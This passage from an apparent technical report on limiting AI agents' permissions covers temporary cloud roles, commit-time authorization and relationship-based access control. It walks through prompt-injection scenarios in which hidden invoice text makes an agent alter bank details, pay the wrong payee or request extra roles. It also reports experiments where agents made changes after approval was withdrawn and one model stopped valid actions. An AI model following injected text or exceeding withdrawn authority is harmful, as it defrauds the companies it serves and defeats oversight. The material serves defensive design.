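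Tenable's 18% is the share of organizations with at least one such role, whether they have one or hundreds. The 52% is harder to interpret because Tenable's own post describes it as a percentage of machine identities, but a Tenable manager in Information Security Buzz describes it as a percentage of organizations that have such identities. The problem would be far larger if half of all machine identities had critical excess permissions than if half of all organizations had at least one such identity.

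All three companies sell products for the problems they describe. In its post, Tenable recommends its own service for activating strong roles only when someone needs them. The data may still be accurate, but the companies choose what to count and how to define "excessive", and their customers are not a random sample of businesses.

Older reports often measured the share of granted access that identities used, such as the 1% figure that Parkinson and colleagues cite. Veza's 2024 release said that nearly all users of AWS and the data platform Snowflake used less than 20% of the resources they could access. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they depend on treating unused permissions as excess.

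### Unused is not the same as unneeded

A permission counts as unused if nobody has used it for some period, usually 90 days, and as unneeded if the work would never require it. D'Antoni and colleagues, most of whom worked at AWS, assume that if an action never appears in the activity log, the application probably does not need permission for it. Tools that use logs to trim policies rely on the same assumption.

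Judging need by recent use fails for rare work. Suppose the accounts-payable role includes permission to export the full ledger for the auditors each January. By October the permission has been unused for nine months, so a 90-day rule would remove it and the January export would fail. A permission to restore payment records from a backup might go unused for five years and then be needed within minutes. The company needs both permissions only occasionally and could make them available on request. PrivLess handles such cases better than a log does, because it counts a request in the code as required even if that code runs once a year.

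The use of a permission doesn't prove that the agent needs it either. If hidden text in an invoice makes the agent edit Larch's bank details, the log records that the agent used its permission to edit supplier records. A tool that learns from that log would keep the permission.

A larger limitation for agents is that the companies' dormancy figures cover months of activity, so they can miss permissions that an agent with a varied job uses at some point but doesn't need for its current task. If the invoice agent uses each of its 40 permissions at least once a quarter, a 90-day report would show no excess, even though the agent needs only two of them to pay invoice 4417.

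### How often excess leads to harm

None of these measurements shows how often someone misused an unused permission. Individual breaches show that broad permissions can make an intrusion worse. In the Capital One breach, which Yeboah-Duako and Datta cite, policies covering every resource exposed more than 700 file stores. But calculating a rate of misuse would require knowing how many unused permissions attackers exploited and how many caused no harm.

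The nearest evidence is a survey of 205 security and infrastructure leaders, commissioned by Teleport (2026), which sells identity systems. Organizations whose AI systems had excessive permissions reported an incident rate of 76%, compared with 17% for those that limited AI to what the task required. Teleport says that the extent of access predicted incidents better than the organization's maturity or the sophistication of its AI.

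That large difference fits the theory that narrower permissions limit damage, but it does not establish that the permissions caused the incidents. A company that has just had an incident is more likely to examine its AI system's permissions and conclude that they were too broad, and a company careful enough to scope permissions by task is probably careful in other ways. The respondents also judged their own permissions, and the survey's overall incident figure of 59% includes incidents they only strongly suspected. In a separate survey by the identity company Lumos, reported in InfoQ's *Teleport Report Finds Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise* (2026), 55% of organizations named excessive privilege as a factor in identity-related incidents. That figure does not distinguish unused permissions from broad ones that people used every day.

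## Temporary role activation in cloud platforms, and grants that end mid-task

Instead of keeping an unused permission active or deleting it, a company can grant it only when needed. *Just-in-time elevation* gives a principal a stronger role on request, for a limited time, so the permission to export the ledger for the auditors could stay off until January. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* suggests this approach for excess permissions that Google's recommendation tool finds. Microsoft and Amazon offer their own versions, and some suit agents better than others.

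### From eligible to expired in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft Entra ID is the identity service for Microsoft 365 and the Azure cloud. Its Privileged Identity Management (PIM) has two kinds of role assignment. An active assignment works immediately, while an eligible one does nothing until its holder activates it. If a clerk were eligible for the accounts-payable role, the process that Microsoft describes would go as follows:

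1. An administrator makes the clerk eligible, permanently or between two dates, and sets a maximum length for each activation.
2. The clerk asks to activate the role, chooses a duration and gives a reason. The administrator can also require multifactor authentication (MFA), such as a code from a phone.
3. If the role needs approval, the approvers receive an email and accept or refuse.
4. PIM makes the role active, and the clerk can use it.
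5. The activation expires. The clerk remains eligible and can start again at step 2.

An activated role gives the same access as a permanent one, so PIM shortens the time a user has that access without changing what the role permits. Microsoft recommends that users limit each activation to the resources they need, but the clerk would still be able to perform every operation the role allows on those resources.

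Microsoft does not allow applications and other software identities to hold eligible assignments to Azure roles, which must be activated before use, "because they can't perform the activation steps". Agents can get temporary access through access packages, which are bundles of group memberships, directory roles and permissions to call other services. According to Microsoft, the agent or its human sponsor can request a package, or an administrator can assign one directly. A request goes through up to three stages of approval, and the access ends on a set date unless the sponsor obtains an extension. Companies give contractors access to a project in much the same way, but the procedure would be laborious for a task as small as processing one invoice.

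The protection also depends on the settings. Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) shows a configuration in which Global Administrator, Entra's most powerful role, requires only MFA to activate. An attacker who steals a token issued after the user passed MFA may be able to activate the role without passing MFA again.

### AWS sessions and Google grants

On AWS, a program can obtain a role's permissions by calling an operation named AssumeRole, which returns temporary credentials. While using them, the program gives up its own permissions in favour of the role's. The caller can also attach a session policy, a further list of permissions that limits this one session. The session then has the permissions

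E = R ∩ S

where R is the set of permissions in the role, S is the set in the session policy, and ∩ means "in both sets". In the example from AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, a role allows its holder to list, read, write and delete files in a storage bucket. The session policy leaves out deletion, so the session can do everything else. A session policy can never add a permission that the role lacks.

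An AWS session policy comes much closer to a task grant than activating a whole role does. For invoice 4417, the host could start a session with two of the role's 40 permissions and limit reading to the stored file that contains the invoice. But AWS policies govern only resources on AWS, so if the payment goes through a separate finance system, the session policy cannot fix the payee or the amount.

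Session policies are optional, so an agent that can call AssumeRole could leave the policy out and receive all 40 permissions. A trusted part of the host should make the call and give the agent only the resulting credentials. Someone also has to determine which permissions each task needs, because AWS doesn't do that here. According to AWS, the policy must fit in 2,048 characters. That is ample for two permissions but could be tight for a task that uses many named resources.

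Each session can have its own name, and an administrator can block one named session without disturbing others that use the same role. AWS can therefore treat a single run of an agent as partly separate from other runs, a distinction that Miller and colleagues found missing from typical access-list systems.

Google's Privileged Access Manager resembles PIM but lets agents request roles. An administrator creates an entitlement, which lists who may request access, which roles they can get, for how long at most, and whether they need approval or a written justification. A successful request produces a grant, and the service removes the roles when the grant ends. Requesters can ask for a subset of the entitlement's roles and resources, and can end a grant early. Google also recommends letting agents "self-elevate", which means requesting a role when an automated task needs it.

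### A stable identity or a new one for each run

In July 2026, Microsoft recommended keeping an agent's identity stable instead of creating a new one for every task, and putting the time limit on the agent's permissions through role activations, short-lived tokens or approvals. A stable identity can have a named owner, and a company can review it, shut it down and trace its actions in the logs. The agent should have a minimal role most of the time and return to it when a workflow ends. Microsoft also recommends roles that match small units of work, such as creating a draft ticket, with separate roles for reading and writing.

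Silverlock's model for Cloudflare seems to take the opposite approach, because it defines an agent as one run of one task. The same program working on tomorrow's schedule counts as a new agent. Before each run, the system takes an approved template for that kind of task and removes any permission that the user who started it or the agent service itself lacks. It then applies the resource owner's rules. This sets the agent's maximum permissions, which can shrink during the run but never grow. Renewing the credential cannot extend the task's maximum lifetime or restore a permission that the system has removed.

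The two approaches can be combined. In Silverlock's worked example, a continuing service exchanges its broad identity for a credential limited to the task, so the logs can show both. The more important difference is what each approach limits. Microsoft's advice calls for narrow roles, but a company could apply only the time limit and leave the role as broad as before. Silverlock's design makes the task part of every decision. It also fixes the complete request, including the recipient, before checking it, and then executes that same request. A payment template that named Larch as payee could therefore stop a payment to someone else.

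### Permission-hours, and an injection that arrives on time

As an illustration, suppose the invoice agent does 200 tasks a year and each takes an hour. A permission-hour is one permission that exists for one hour.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Permission-hours a year | Permissions usable while the agent reads an invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role held all year | 40 × 24 × 365 | 350,400 | 40 |
| Role activated for each task | 40 × 1 × 200 | 8,000 | 40 |
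| Two permissions for each task | 2 × 1 × 200 | 400 | 2 |

Activating the role only when needed removes almost 98% of the original 350,400 permission-hours. Narrowing it to two permissions removes another 7,600, which is 95% of the remainder, so the time limit accounts for nearly all of the reduction in permission-hours.

The measure applies to an attacker who obtains the agent's credentials at a random moment and tries them once. The role would be active for 200 of the year's 8,760 hours, so the attacker would have about a 2% chance of finding it usable. But Compass Security points out that an attacker with a stolen refresh token, which can be used to obtain new access tokens, can wait until the real user activates the role and then request a token that includes it.

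An attacker using prompt injection does not have to wait, because the agent reads the hidden text while working on the invoice, when the role is already active. If the company activates the whole role, all 40 permissions are usable at that moment, as they would be under a standing role. The two-permission grant protects Larch's bank details but does not by itself prevent a payment to the wrong payee or a double payment.

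If the agent can elevate itself, the hidden text may not have to arrive while the role is active. An attacker could use the text to instruct the agent to request a role that it is eligible for but does not currently have, and to give a plausible reason. Unless an approver refuses the request, an eligible role is nearly as useful to the attacker as a standing one.

Temporary activation also reduces permission-hours less for busy agents. If the role stayed active for eight hours on each of 250 working days, the total would be 80,000 permission-hours. An agent that paid invoices around the clock would need the role all year, so temporary activation would not reduce the total.

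### When access outlasts the role

Suppose a half-hour activation ends at 10:30. PIM removes the active assignment within seconds, but other services may not notice.

According to Microsoft, Entra access tokens last one hour by default. A token issued at 10:29 therefore remains valid until 11:29. If it includes the role, and the receiving service relies on the token without checking again, the agent keeps the role's permissions for 59 minutes after the activation ends at 10:30. Microsoft tried shorter tokens and found that they made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk.

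Microsoft instead developed continuous access evaluation, in which Entra notifies a service when something important changes and the service rejects the affected tokens before they expire. Because access can be cut off this way, tokens in these sessions can last up to 28 hours. The listed events include account deletion, a password change and an administrator's decision to revoke a user's sessions, but not the end of a role activation. Notifications can take up to 15 minutes, and a change in group membership can take up to a day to reach some services. The longer delay matters for agents because access packages often give them access by adding them to groups.

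*Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* (michev.info) describes a test in which a practitioner deleted a software identity but could still send requests with its token for up to 24 hours after Entra issued it. The practitioner suspected that licensing might explain the result, and a single test does not show how common the problem is.

Applications can also store a user's role from an earlier check, and Microsoft warns that they may continue to allow access after the role is deactivated. It tells companies to make sure that applications cancel their own sessions and reject tokens from people who have lost access, even if the tokens are still valid. Users also can't deactivate a role in the first five minutes, so an agent that pays an invoice in one minute would keep the role for at least four more.

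AWS handles withdrawal better because it evaluates a credential's permissions on every request. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that a change to a role also affects credentials issued earlier, although it may take a few minutes. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes how an administrator can also deny all sessions that began before a chosen time. Otherwise, a session lasts as long as the caller requested. The default is one hour, and the company can allow up to 12, according to AWS. Google's service ends a grant by removing the role from the resource's access policy, and that change also takes time to spread through its systems.

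Relationship-based systems can have similar delays when they check permissions against stale data. In all these cases, the company has withdrawn the permission, but part of its software is still using the old answer. An agent may also cause this problem by preparing an action while it has permission and carrying it out after the permission has ended.

### Seventeen approvals that did not cover the action

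*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this gap between approval and execution. An agent reads an approval, prepares a request and sends it some time later. If the approver changes their mind in between, the service may still carry out the request and report success.

To check whether such failures happen in real products, Santos-Grueiro collected security advisories, the notices that software makers publish when they fix a vulnerability. Each had to name a fixed version, an approval or rule set by the operator, and a lasting action that the approval did not cover. Of the seventeen advisories that met these conditions, thirteen concerned the agent OpenClaw, two the code editor Cursor, and two the coding agent Claude Code.

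In 12 of the 17 cases, the product did something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed between approval and execution. For example, Cursor showed the user a command without some of its arguments. OpenClaw treated approval of a command in one directory as approval to run it in another. If a branch had the same name as the plugin version the user had approved, Claude Code could install the latest version from that branch instead.

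In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after something had changed. OpenClaw ran an approved script after someone had rewritten it, and ran an approved command although the system's settings now pointed to a different program. It also ran a queued action after the operator had tightened the policy.

That last case is the closest to a role that expires mid-task. In the other four, the approval was still in force but what it referred to had changed. None of the 17 involved a temporary cloud role. The advisories are better evidence for the need to specify the exact action in an approval than for the claim that expired permissions cause many incidents. A failure rate can't be estimated from them either, because they cover only flaws that someone found and fixed.

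### Checking permission at the moment of the change

Surapani and colleagues recommend authorizing an agent at each tool call, where a broad credential issued at the start would otherwise decide. Santos-Grueiro moves the check later still, to the moment when the service makes the change permanent. Under *commit-time authorization*, the service needs at least one complete justification that is valid at that moment. A justification has five parts, shown here with the invoice as an illustration:

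| Part | What it establishes | Invoice 4417 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live permission covers this exact action | A manager's approval to pay the invoice is still in force |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | Larch's supplier record has not changed since the approval |
| Dependencies | Earlier steps are complete | The warehouse has confirmed delivery |
| Binding | The request matches the approved action | The request is for 480 euros, to Larch, for this invoice |
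| Eligibility | This run may still act | Nobody has cancelled the agent's run |

Some of the parts may be unnecessary for a given action, but the grant and the binding are always required. For an action c, the condition is

∃J: live(g, c) ∧ current(P) ∧ ready(O) ∧ bound(b, c) ∧ eligible(e)

where J is a justification and g, P, O, b and e are its grant, premises, dependencies, binding and eligibility. The symbol ∃ means "there is at least one" and ∧ means "and". The parts must come from trusted services, which sign them, and must all belong to the same justification.

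The last requirement is needed because two invalid approvals can look valid when combined. Suppose a manager approves the payment when Larch's supplier record is at version 7. Someone then changes the bank details, which creates version 8. A second manager approves the payment based on version 8, then withdraws that approval. A system that checks the parts separately would find a live approval from the first manager and a current version number from the second, but no live approval covers a payment to the new account. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this failure with support tickets instead of invoices, but only in constructed cases. None of the advisories described it.

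The service must also make the check and the change atomic, performing them as one indivisible step. Otherwise someone could withdraw the approval between the two. This is harder when one service stores approvals and another makes the change. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service issues a reservation, which is a short-lived, single-use permission for that exact action. The other service uses up the reservation as it makes the change.

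A reservation can remain valid after the approval behind it is withdrawn. If it lasts for time τ and each service's clock is accurate to within ε, the service can act on it for at most τ + 2ε after it was issued. With a one-second reservation, the service may therefore keep acting for about a second after the withdrawal. Making withdrawals take effect immediately would require a way to cancel reservations or to coordinate the two services.

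Commit-time authorization prevents more of the invoice misuses than role activation does. The agent can pass on an approval's identifier but cannot create or alter the approval, so hidden text can't produce a valid justification for a payment to another account. Commit-time authorization doesn't prevent a double payment unless the company makes the grant single-use, because an ordinary approval remains valid after the first payment. If the manager approved the account number from the forged invoice, the payment would also go through, because it would match the approval.

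### What agents did when approval disappeared

Santos-Grueiro then tested whether agents would notice on their own that they had lost permission. Five models carried out 18 office-style tasks on local services and were told to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed a condition. In some runs the agent received no signal, in some it received a factual notice, and in others it had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent completed its task by making a change it no longer had permission to make.

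| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The first column overstates how careless the agents were. In 22 of the 36 runs, no tool could have revealed the change, so any agent that finished the task broke the rule. In the other 14, the ordinary reading tools would have shown it. GPT still made the unauthorized change in 8 of those 14 runs, and Sonnet did in 9. Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused many of the requests as possible cyber misuse.

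Notices worked well for the three strongest models. Most of Qwen's failures with notices occurred because it sent the final write together with the preparation step, before the notice could arrive. A status tool helped only if the agent used it. GPT checked it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet in 12.

Simply telling a model that a record is stale can also make it too cautious. In a separate experiment, models saw the result of a validity check and had to either commit the action or stop. GPT committed only 4 of 215 actions flagged as invalid, but it also stopped all 54 valid ones. Its stated reason was that it could not repeat the check, which the experiment did not allow. Qwen committed 207 of the 215 invalid actions.

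Standard tests of agents may not detect when an agent acts after its approval has been withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro withdrew approval just before the first change in three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark that scores an agent by comparing the final database with the correct one. Four of the models made the change anyway in all three tasks, and the official scorer gave each of them full credit.

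### What the services prevented

In the enforcement experiments, the service determines whether an action goes through. In one, agents fixed bugs in a popular Python library and published the code. Permission for the main release was withdrawn without notice after the agent had read the approval. When the service checked only that the code and its destination were unchanged, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published the main release in all 12 runs. When it also checked the approval, no main release went through. In 11 of those 12 runs, the agents instead published to a separately approved test version, which their instructions named as the fallback. In the remaining run, the agent stopped.

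Another experiment used 300 requests to compare several checks across separate approval and ticket services. Checking that the ticket had not changed missed every withdrawn approval, because withdrawing an approval does not alter the ticket. Rereading both services just before the write caught approvals that had already been withdrawn but missed those withdrawn after the reread. The reservation caught both, and it still allowed changes that had a valid alternative approval.

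Santos-Grueiro also tested LangChain, a common framework for building agents. Its approval feature shows a person the proposed call and runs it after they accept, without checking whether anything has changed in the meantime. In 23 runs where something had changed, the standard version made 28 writes, all without permission. With the commit-time check, the service refused all 28. The model had no turn between the change and the write, so better judgement by the agent could not have prevented the writes.

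The check added an average of between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds to the admission step, compared with a simpler authorizer, in a process that took about 50 milliseconds. Santos-Grueiro also proved the central safety properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proofs assume that every change passes through the protected service, the trusted services are honest, and the policy lists every relevant fact.

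The protected services' perfect scores were almost guaranteed, because the services and the experiment's scorer applied the same rule. The results show that the method works in several systems and that agents can often recover from a refusal, but not that a company will write the right rule. The office-style tasks were also synthetic, and each model attempted each task only once per condition.

### Approvals that people stop reading

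All these checks depend on the original approver having considered the request. Silverlock argues, without measurements, that people who constantly receive harmless requests soon accept them without reading, as many users did when Windows kept asking them to confirm changes. The 93% approval rate that Parkinson and colleagues cite is consistent with this argument but does not prove it, since most of the requests may have deserved approval. Baumer and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence, because their participants approved more than half of the permissions they reviewed, although exactly half were excessive. However, the participants were reviewing existing access at leisure, not answering an agent that was waiting to continue.

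A manager could read 200 requests a year with some care, but not the about 15,000 that the invoice agent would make at sixty invoices a day. Silverlock would have people approve a template for each kind of task, and then only high-risk individual actions. Careful reading can also fail if the request is incomplete, as it was for the Cursor users who could not see all of a command's arguments.

Companies can automate the decision instead. Google Cloud lets service accounts and agents act as approvers, for example by confirming that a request matches a ticket in the company's support system. This is useful if someone other than the requesting agent opened the ticket. If the invoice agent can open tickets, hidden text could make it create one and then request the role, and the automatic approver would find a match. An approver that is a language model could also read the injected text in the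 agent's justification. For sensitive roles, Google lets administrators require two levels of approval, with up to five approvals at each.

Each added approval increases the time an agent may have to wait. Google's access requests lapse if nobody answers within 24 hours, although requesters can schedule access up to seven days ahead. The software company Emarsys accepts a gap in its controls to avoid such waits. According to its *Privileged Access Management (PAM)*, staff need approval from a colleague or manager during business hours but get full access without approval when on call. O'Connor and Loomis's estimates of the time staff lose without access suggest why companies make such exceptions, although the estimates cover ordinary roles, not waits for temporary ones.

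Very short grants can also fail because of ordinary delays. When Santos-Grueiro ran sixteen workers in one program, almost none could use a reservation within 100 milliseconds, because the median delay before use was 342 milliseconds. Giving each worker its own process raised completion to about 95%, as long as the workers were changing different records.

People encounter the same problem on a longer timescale. Frank-Azure (2025), in *access denied in azure after to converting to Azure role-based access control*, asked a Microsoft forum for help after losing access to a system, and learned that the owner role had been active for only eight hours at a time. A person can activate the role again and continue. An agent whose permission expires after it pays Larch, but before it records the result, may obtain a new grant and start the task over. If the new grant has no record of the first payment,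 the agent will pay Larch again.

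## Google Zanzibar: permissions computed from relationships

A temporary role still contains all the permissions the company put in it for a range of tasks. Relationship-based access control doesn't need to bundle permissions this way. The system stores facts, such as "Anna belongs to the Berlin team" or "this invoice is in that folder", and uses them to decide whether to allow a request. A company can add a fact about a single task and remove it when the task ends. The best-known system of this kind is Zanzibar, which Google built to handle permissions for Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube and its cloud services.

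### Tuples, rules and a check by hand

As Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, explain, the system stores each fact as a relation tuple of the form

object#relation@user

For example, invoice:4417#owner@ben means that Ben owns invoice 4417. A tuple can also name a userset instead of one user. A userset is everyone who has a certain relation to a certain object. The userset group:accounts#member contains all members of the accounts group, so Zanzibar doesn't need a separate mechanism for groups.

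Each application that uses Zanzibar defines rewrite rules for each type of object, so it doesn't have to store a separate tuple for every permission that follows from another, such as an owner's permission to view. A rule can use the tuples stored for a relation, another relation on the same object, or a relation on a linked object, such as the viewers of the folder that contains a document. It can combine these sets of users by union, intersection or exclusion. With exclusion, a company could admit everyone in accounts except people on a blocked list.

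Suppose the rule for invoices is

viewer = direct viewers ∪ owners ∪ viewers of the parent folder

and the database contains five tuples:

| | Tuple | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | invoice:4417#owner@ben | Ben owns the invoice |
| 2 | invoice:4417#parent@folder:payables | The invoice is in the payables folder |
| 3 | folder:payables#viewer@group:accounts#member | Members of accounts can view the folder |
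| 4 | group:accounts#member@group:berlin#member | Members of the Berlin team are members of accounts |
| 5 | group:berlin#member@anna | Anna is in the Berlin team |

Anna asks to view invoice 4417. No tuple makes her a direct viewer, and the only owner is Ben, so her access depends on the parent folder. Tuple 2 leads to the payables folder, tuple 3 to the accounts group, tuple 4 to the Berlin team, and tuple 5 to Anna, so she can view the invoice. If an administrator deletes tuple 5, Anna loses access to the invoice and everything else she could reach only through the Berlin team.

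Without rewrite rules, the check is

CHECK(U, o#r) = (a tuple o#r@U exists) ∨ (a tuple o#r@U′ exists and CHECK(U, U′))

where U is the user, o the object, r the relation, U′ a userset and ∨ means "or". The definition refers to itself, which is why the check can follow a chain of groups of any length. Zanzibar explores the branches at the same time and stops when one of them settles the answer. Long chains are slow to follow, so for applications with deeply nested groups it keeps an index called Leopard, which lists in advance all the groups inside each group.

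### The new enemy problem

Google copies its permission data to more than 30 locations, and a copy can be a few seconds old. In an example from Pang and colleagues, Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add new material to the document. If a server checks Bob's request against data from before his removal, he can read the new material. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. It can also arise when Alice removes Bob from a folder and Charlie then moves new documents into it.

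Zanzibar could avoid the problem by consulting the latest data for every check, but servers around the world would have to synchronize each time. It uses consistency tokens called zookies instead:

1. When someone saves new content, the application asks Zanzibar to check that person's permission against the latest data.
2. If the person has permission, Zanzibar returns a zookie, which encodes a timestamp later than any permission change that came before the new content.
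3. The application stores the zookie with the content.
4. When Bob tries to read the content, the application sends the zookie along with the check. Zanzibar must then use data at least as recent as the timestamp, and that data includes Bob's removal.

The method depends on Google's Spanner database, which gives each write a timestamp that respects the order of related events.

Zookies protect new content, but Bob might still be able to read the old version for a short time, because a check with an older zookie can use data from before his removal. Similarly, an agent whose task has just ended might still be able to read an invoice that hasn't changed. A payment is safer if the finance system treats it as a change to content, since Zanzibar checks changes against the latest data. However, the check and the change don't have to happen in one transaction, so permission could end between them.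 Santos-Grueiro's commit-time authorization is meant to close that gap.

### Zanzibar's size and speed in 2019

At the time of the paper, Zanzibar stored more than two trillion tuples in nearly 100 terabytes and ran on over 10,000 servers. In one week of December 2018, checks peaked at about 4.2 million a second and writes at about 25,000.

Most checks could use data more than ten seconds old. For these checks, the median response time that week peaked at about 3 milliseconds, the 95th percentile at 11 and the 99.9th at 93. Availability had stayed above 99.999% for three years. Google measured this by replaying a sample of real requests and counting each as successful if answered within five seconds, or 15 seconds if it needed very recent data. These limits are lenient compared with the usual response times, but few companies need a permission system nearly this large.

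### SpiceDB and OpenFGA

Two open-source systems, SpiceDB and OpenFGA, make the design available to other companies. AuthZed develops SpiceDB and offers SpiceBox, which uses SpiceDB to enforce permissions on AI coding agents. The identity company Auth0 created OpenFGA and sells a hosted version called Auth0 FGA. OpenFGA is now a Cloud Native Computing Foundation project.

SpiceDB and OpenFGA both support permissions that expire. Google has published nothing about how Zanzibar does this, according to *The Evolution of Expiration* (Zelinskie, 2025). Since version 1.40, SpiceDB has let users set an expiry time on a tuple. It ignores the tuple once the database's clock reaches that time, but by default the record stays in the database for another 24 hours (AuthZed, *Writing Relationships that Expire*). OpenFGA instead evaluates a condition, a short expression attached to a tuple, using the current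 time supplied by whoever requests the check. An agent that could make that request itself could give a false time and keep an expired permission.

The two systems have also handled the new enemy problem differently. AuthZed's *Read-After-Write Consistency* describes ZedTokens, which work like zookies. OpenFGA's *Query Consistency Modes* mentions only that the project is considering a similar feature. This affects how long a deleted permission can keep working:

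| System | Default behaviour | Stricter option |
|---|---|---|
| SpiceDB | Uses data that may be about 5 seconds old, or older with some settings | Send a ZedToken, or ask for fully current data |
| OpenFGA | Reads the database directly, because caching is off | If caching is on, skip the cache for a given request |
| Auth0 FGA | Uses two caches of 10 seconds each, so a deleted tuple can count for up to 20 seconds | Skip the caches, though copies in other regions may still lag |

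The stricter options are slower, so OpenFGA recommends using them only when something has changed recently. Its sample code reverses this, using the cache for a recently changed record and querying the database for an old one. A developer who copied it would get stale answers about recently changed records.

### A task with three tuples

Auth0's *Intent, Not Just Permissions* applies Zanzibar's design to agents by making each task an object. In its example, a user named Carla tells a scheduling agent to arrange a meeting with the design team.

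1. A language model reads Carla's request and the descriptions of the available tools, and selects the one for creating calendar events.
2. The application creates a task with a random identifier and writes three tuples. One makes the agent the task's assignee, one records Carla as its initiator, and one links the task to the calendar tool.
3. Before each tool call, the application checks whether the agent can call that tool. The check succeeds for the calendar but fails if the agent tries to send a message on Slack.
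4. When the task is complete, the application deletes the three tuples.

The weakness is in step 3, where the check includes the agent and the tool but not the task. It succeeds if any path connects the two, including a path through another task. Suppose the invoice agent has two open tasks, one to pay Larch and one from a manager to update a different supplier's bank details. Larch's invoice contains a hidden instruction to change Larch's bank details. When the agent tries to follow it, the check finds a path to the editing tool through the manager's task and allows the call. The agent has become a confused deputy, even though each task had only the tools it needed.

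Auth0 acknowledges a related gap in the tool check, which ignores who started the task. Its sample code therefore checks separately that Carla is the initiator. Passing both checks still doesn't prove that Carla's task includes the tool, because the initiator check covers one particular task and the tool check accepts any task assigned to the agent.

OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents* describes a better version, in which the task is the subject of the check. The request succeeds only if the task has the permission and the calling agent is linked to that task. A permission can also cover one resource instead of a whole tool.

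### Invoice 4417 as a task

In that version, Maria, a manager, might ask for the invoice payment at 10:00, and the host would name it task 83.

| Tuple | Meaning |
|---|---|
| agent:payables#task@task:83 | The agent is working on task 83 |
| task:83#initiator@maria | Maria requested the task |
| invoice:4417#can_read@task:83, until 10:15 | Task 83 can read invoice 4417 |
| invoice:4417#can_pay@task:83, until 10:15 | Task 83 can pay invoice 4417 |

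The rule for payment is an intersection:

can_pay = tasks with an unexpired payment tuple ∩ tasks of the calling agent

Before the agent pays, the host checks whether task 83 can pay invoice 4417 and identifies the calling agent. OpenFGA accepts the agent's identity as a contextual tuple, a fact that applies to one check and doesn't need to be stored. Task 83 is in both sets, so the payment can go ahead. The host then deletes all four tuples. If the deletion fails, which Auth0 warns can happen, the permissions still expire at 10:15.

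The host, not the agent, must fill in the task number. Otherwise hidden text could make the agent name another of its open tasks, and the check would succeed because the agent is linked to that task too.

OpenFGA also lets a company grant a tool to every task in a session, or to every task an agent ever has, when a user chooses "always allow". That choice replaces a task-scoped permission with a standing one.

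### Which of the three misuses it stops

The task tuples prevent the agent from changing Larch's bank details, because nothing links task 83 to the supplier record.

The check establishes that the task can pay invoice 4417 but doesn't compare the account number in the request with anything, so it doesn't prevent payment to the wrong payee. An experiment in *ToolFence* (2026) suggests how much this omission matters. It used 285 harmful actions that a small model, Qwen3-8B, proposed after attacks in simulated banking tasks and in cases where someone had tampered with an agent's memory. Limiting each task to the tools it needed blocked only 31, and most of the others misused a tool that the task was supposed to have. The most detailed of four levels of permission let through five, all from one task in which the user's request itself gave the attacker's account as that of a new landlord.

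Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) confirms that relationships alone can't limit amounts, but an OpenFGA condition can. In its example, a tuple for a customer-support agent contains a refund limit of $50, so a check for a $75 refund fails. A company could store Larch's account number and the 480 euros the same way. If the tuple and the request give different values for the same item, OpenFGA uses the one in the tuple, so an agent couldn't replace the approved amount. Such a condition checks a request's arguments, which is what policy engines such as Cedar are designed to do. The host must also send the bank the same payee and amount that it submitted for the check.

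A double payment is possible as long as the payment tuple exists. The host could delete it straight after the first payment, but with Auth0's caches a second request could still succeed several seconds later. OpenFGA's documentation offers a limit on the number of calls:

current_tool_count < max_tool_calls

With a maximum of one, the first payment passes because the count is zero, and the second fails. But OpenFGA doesn't keep the count, so the host has to supply it, and if two requests arrive together, the host may send a count of zero with both. The host must also decide what to count. Counting only confirmed payments lets an agent pay again if it never receives the bank's confirmation, while counting attempts prevents it from retrying a payment that failed.

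### Compared with capabilities

Each task is its own subject, so subjects are more fine-grained than in typical access-list systems. The host revokes a task's access by deleting its tuples, though caching can delay the effect. The deletion also ends access for any sub-agent working under the same task, but if a sub-agent has its own task, the host must delete that task's tuples as well.

When an agent delegates work, OpenFGA recommends giving the sub-agent a new task with fewer permissions. However, whoever writes the tuples could give the sub-agent more permissions than the delegating agent has, which a capability would prevent.

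Whether the agent has ambient authority depends on whether the permission check names the task. In Auth0's example it doesn't, so the agent's requests draw on the permissions of all its open tasks. If the check does name the task, the request selects the permissions it relies on. The agent is then like Tymshare's compiler after the programmers added the system call to switch hats, and it has the same remaining weakness. Within a task, the request still names an invoice, and the system looks up separately whether the task can pay it. Suppose task 83 covered a batch of invoices, including a disputed one that the agent was supposed to read but not pay. If the host had granted the task permission to pay the whole batch, hidden text could supply just the name of the disputed invoice, and the check would find a valid permission in the task.

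*Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026), a working-group draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, makes the same argument about all identity-based delegation. Karp contributed to the draft, so it does not independently confirm his earlier argument. Surapani and colleagues caution that the alternative, a capability, also gives an agent too much authority if it covers an entire email service. A tuple for one invoice may well be safer than a capability for the whole finance system.

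Neither method checks whether a series of permitted steps makes sense together. Surapani and colleagues note that relationships cannot express whether a sequence of steps stays within its approved purpose. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a related case in which an agent draws on several sources it is allowed to read and produces a result that nobody authorized.

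### What it costs to write tuples for every task

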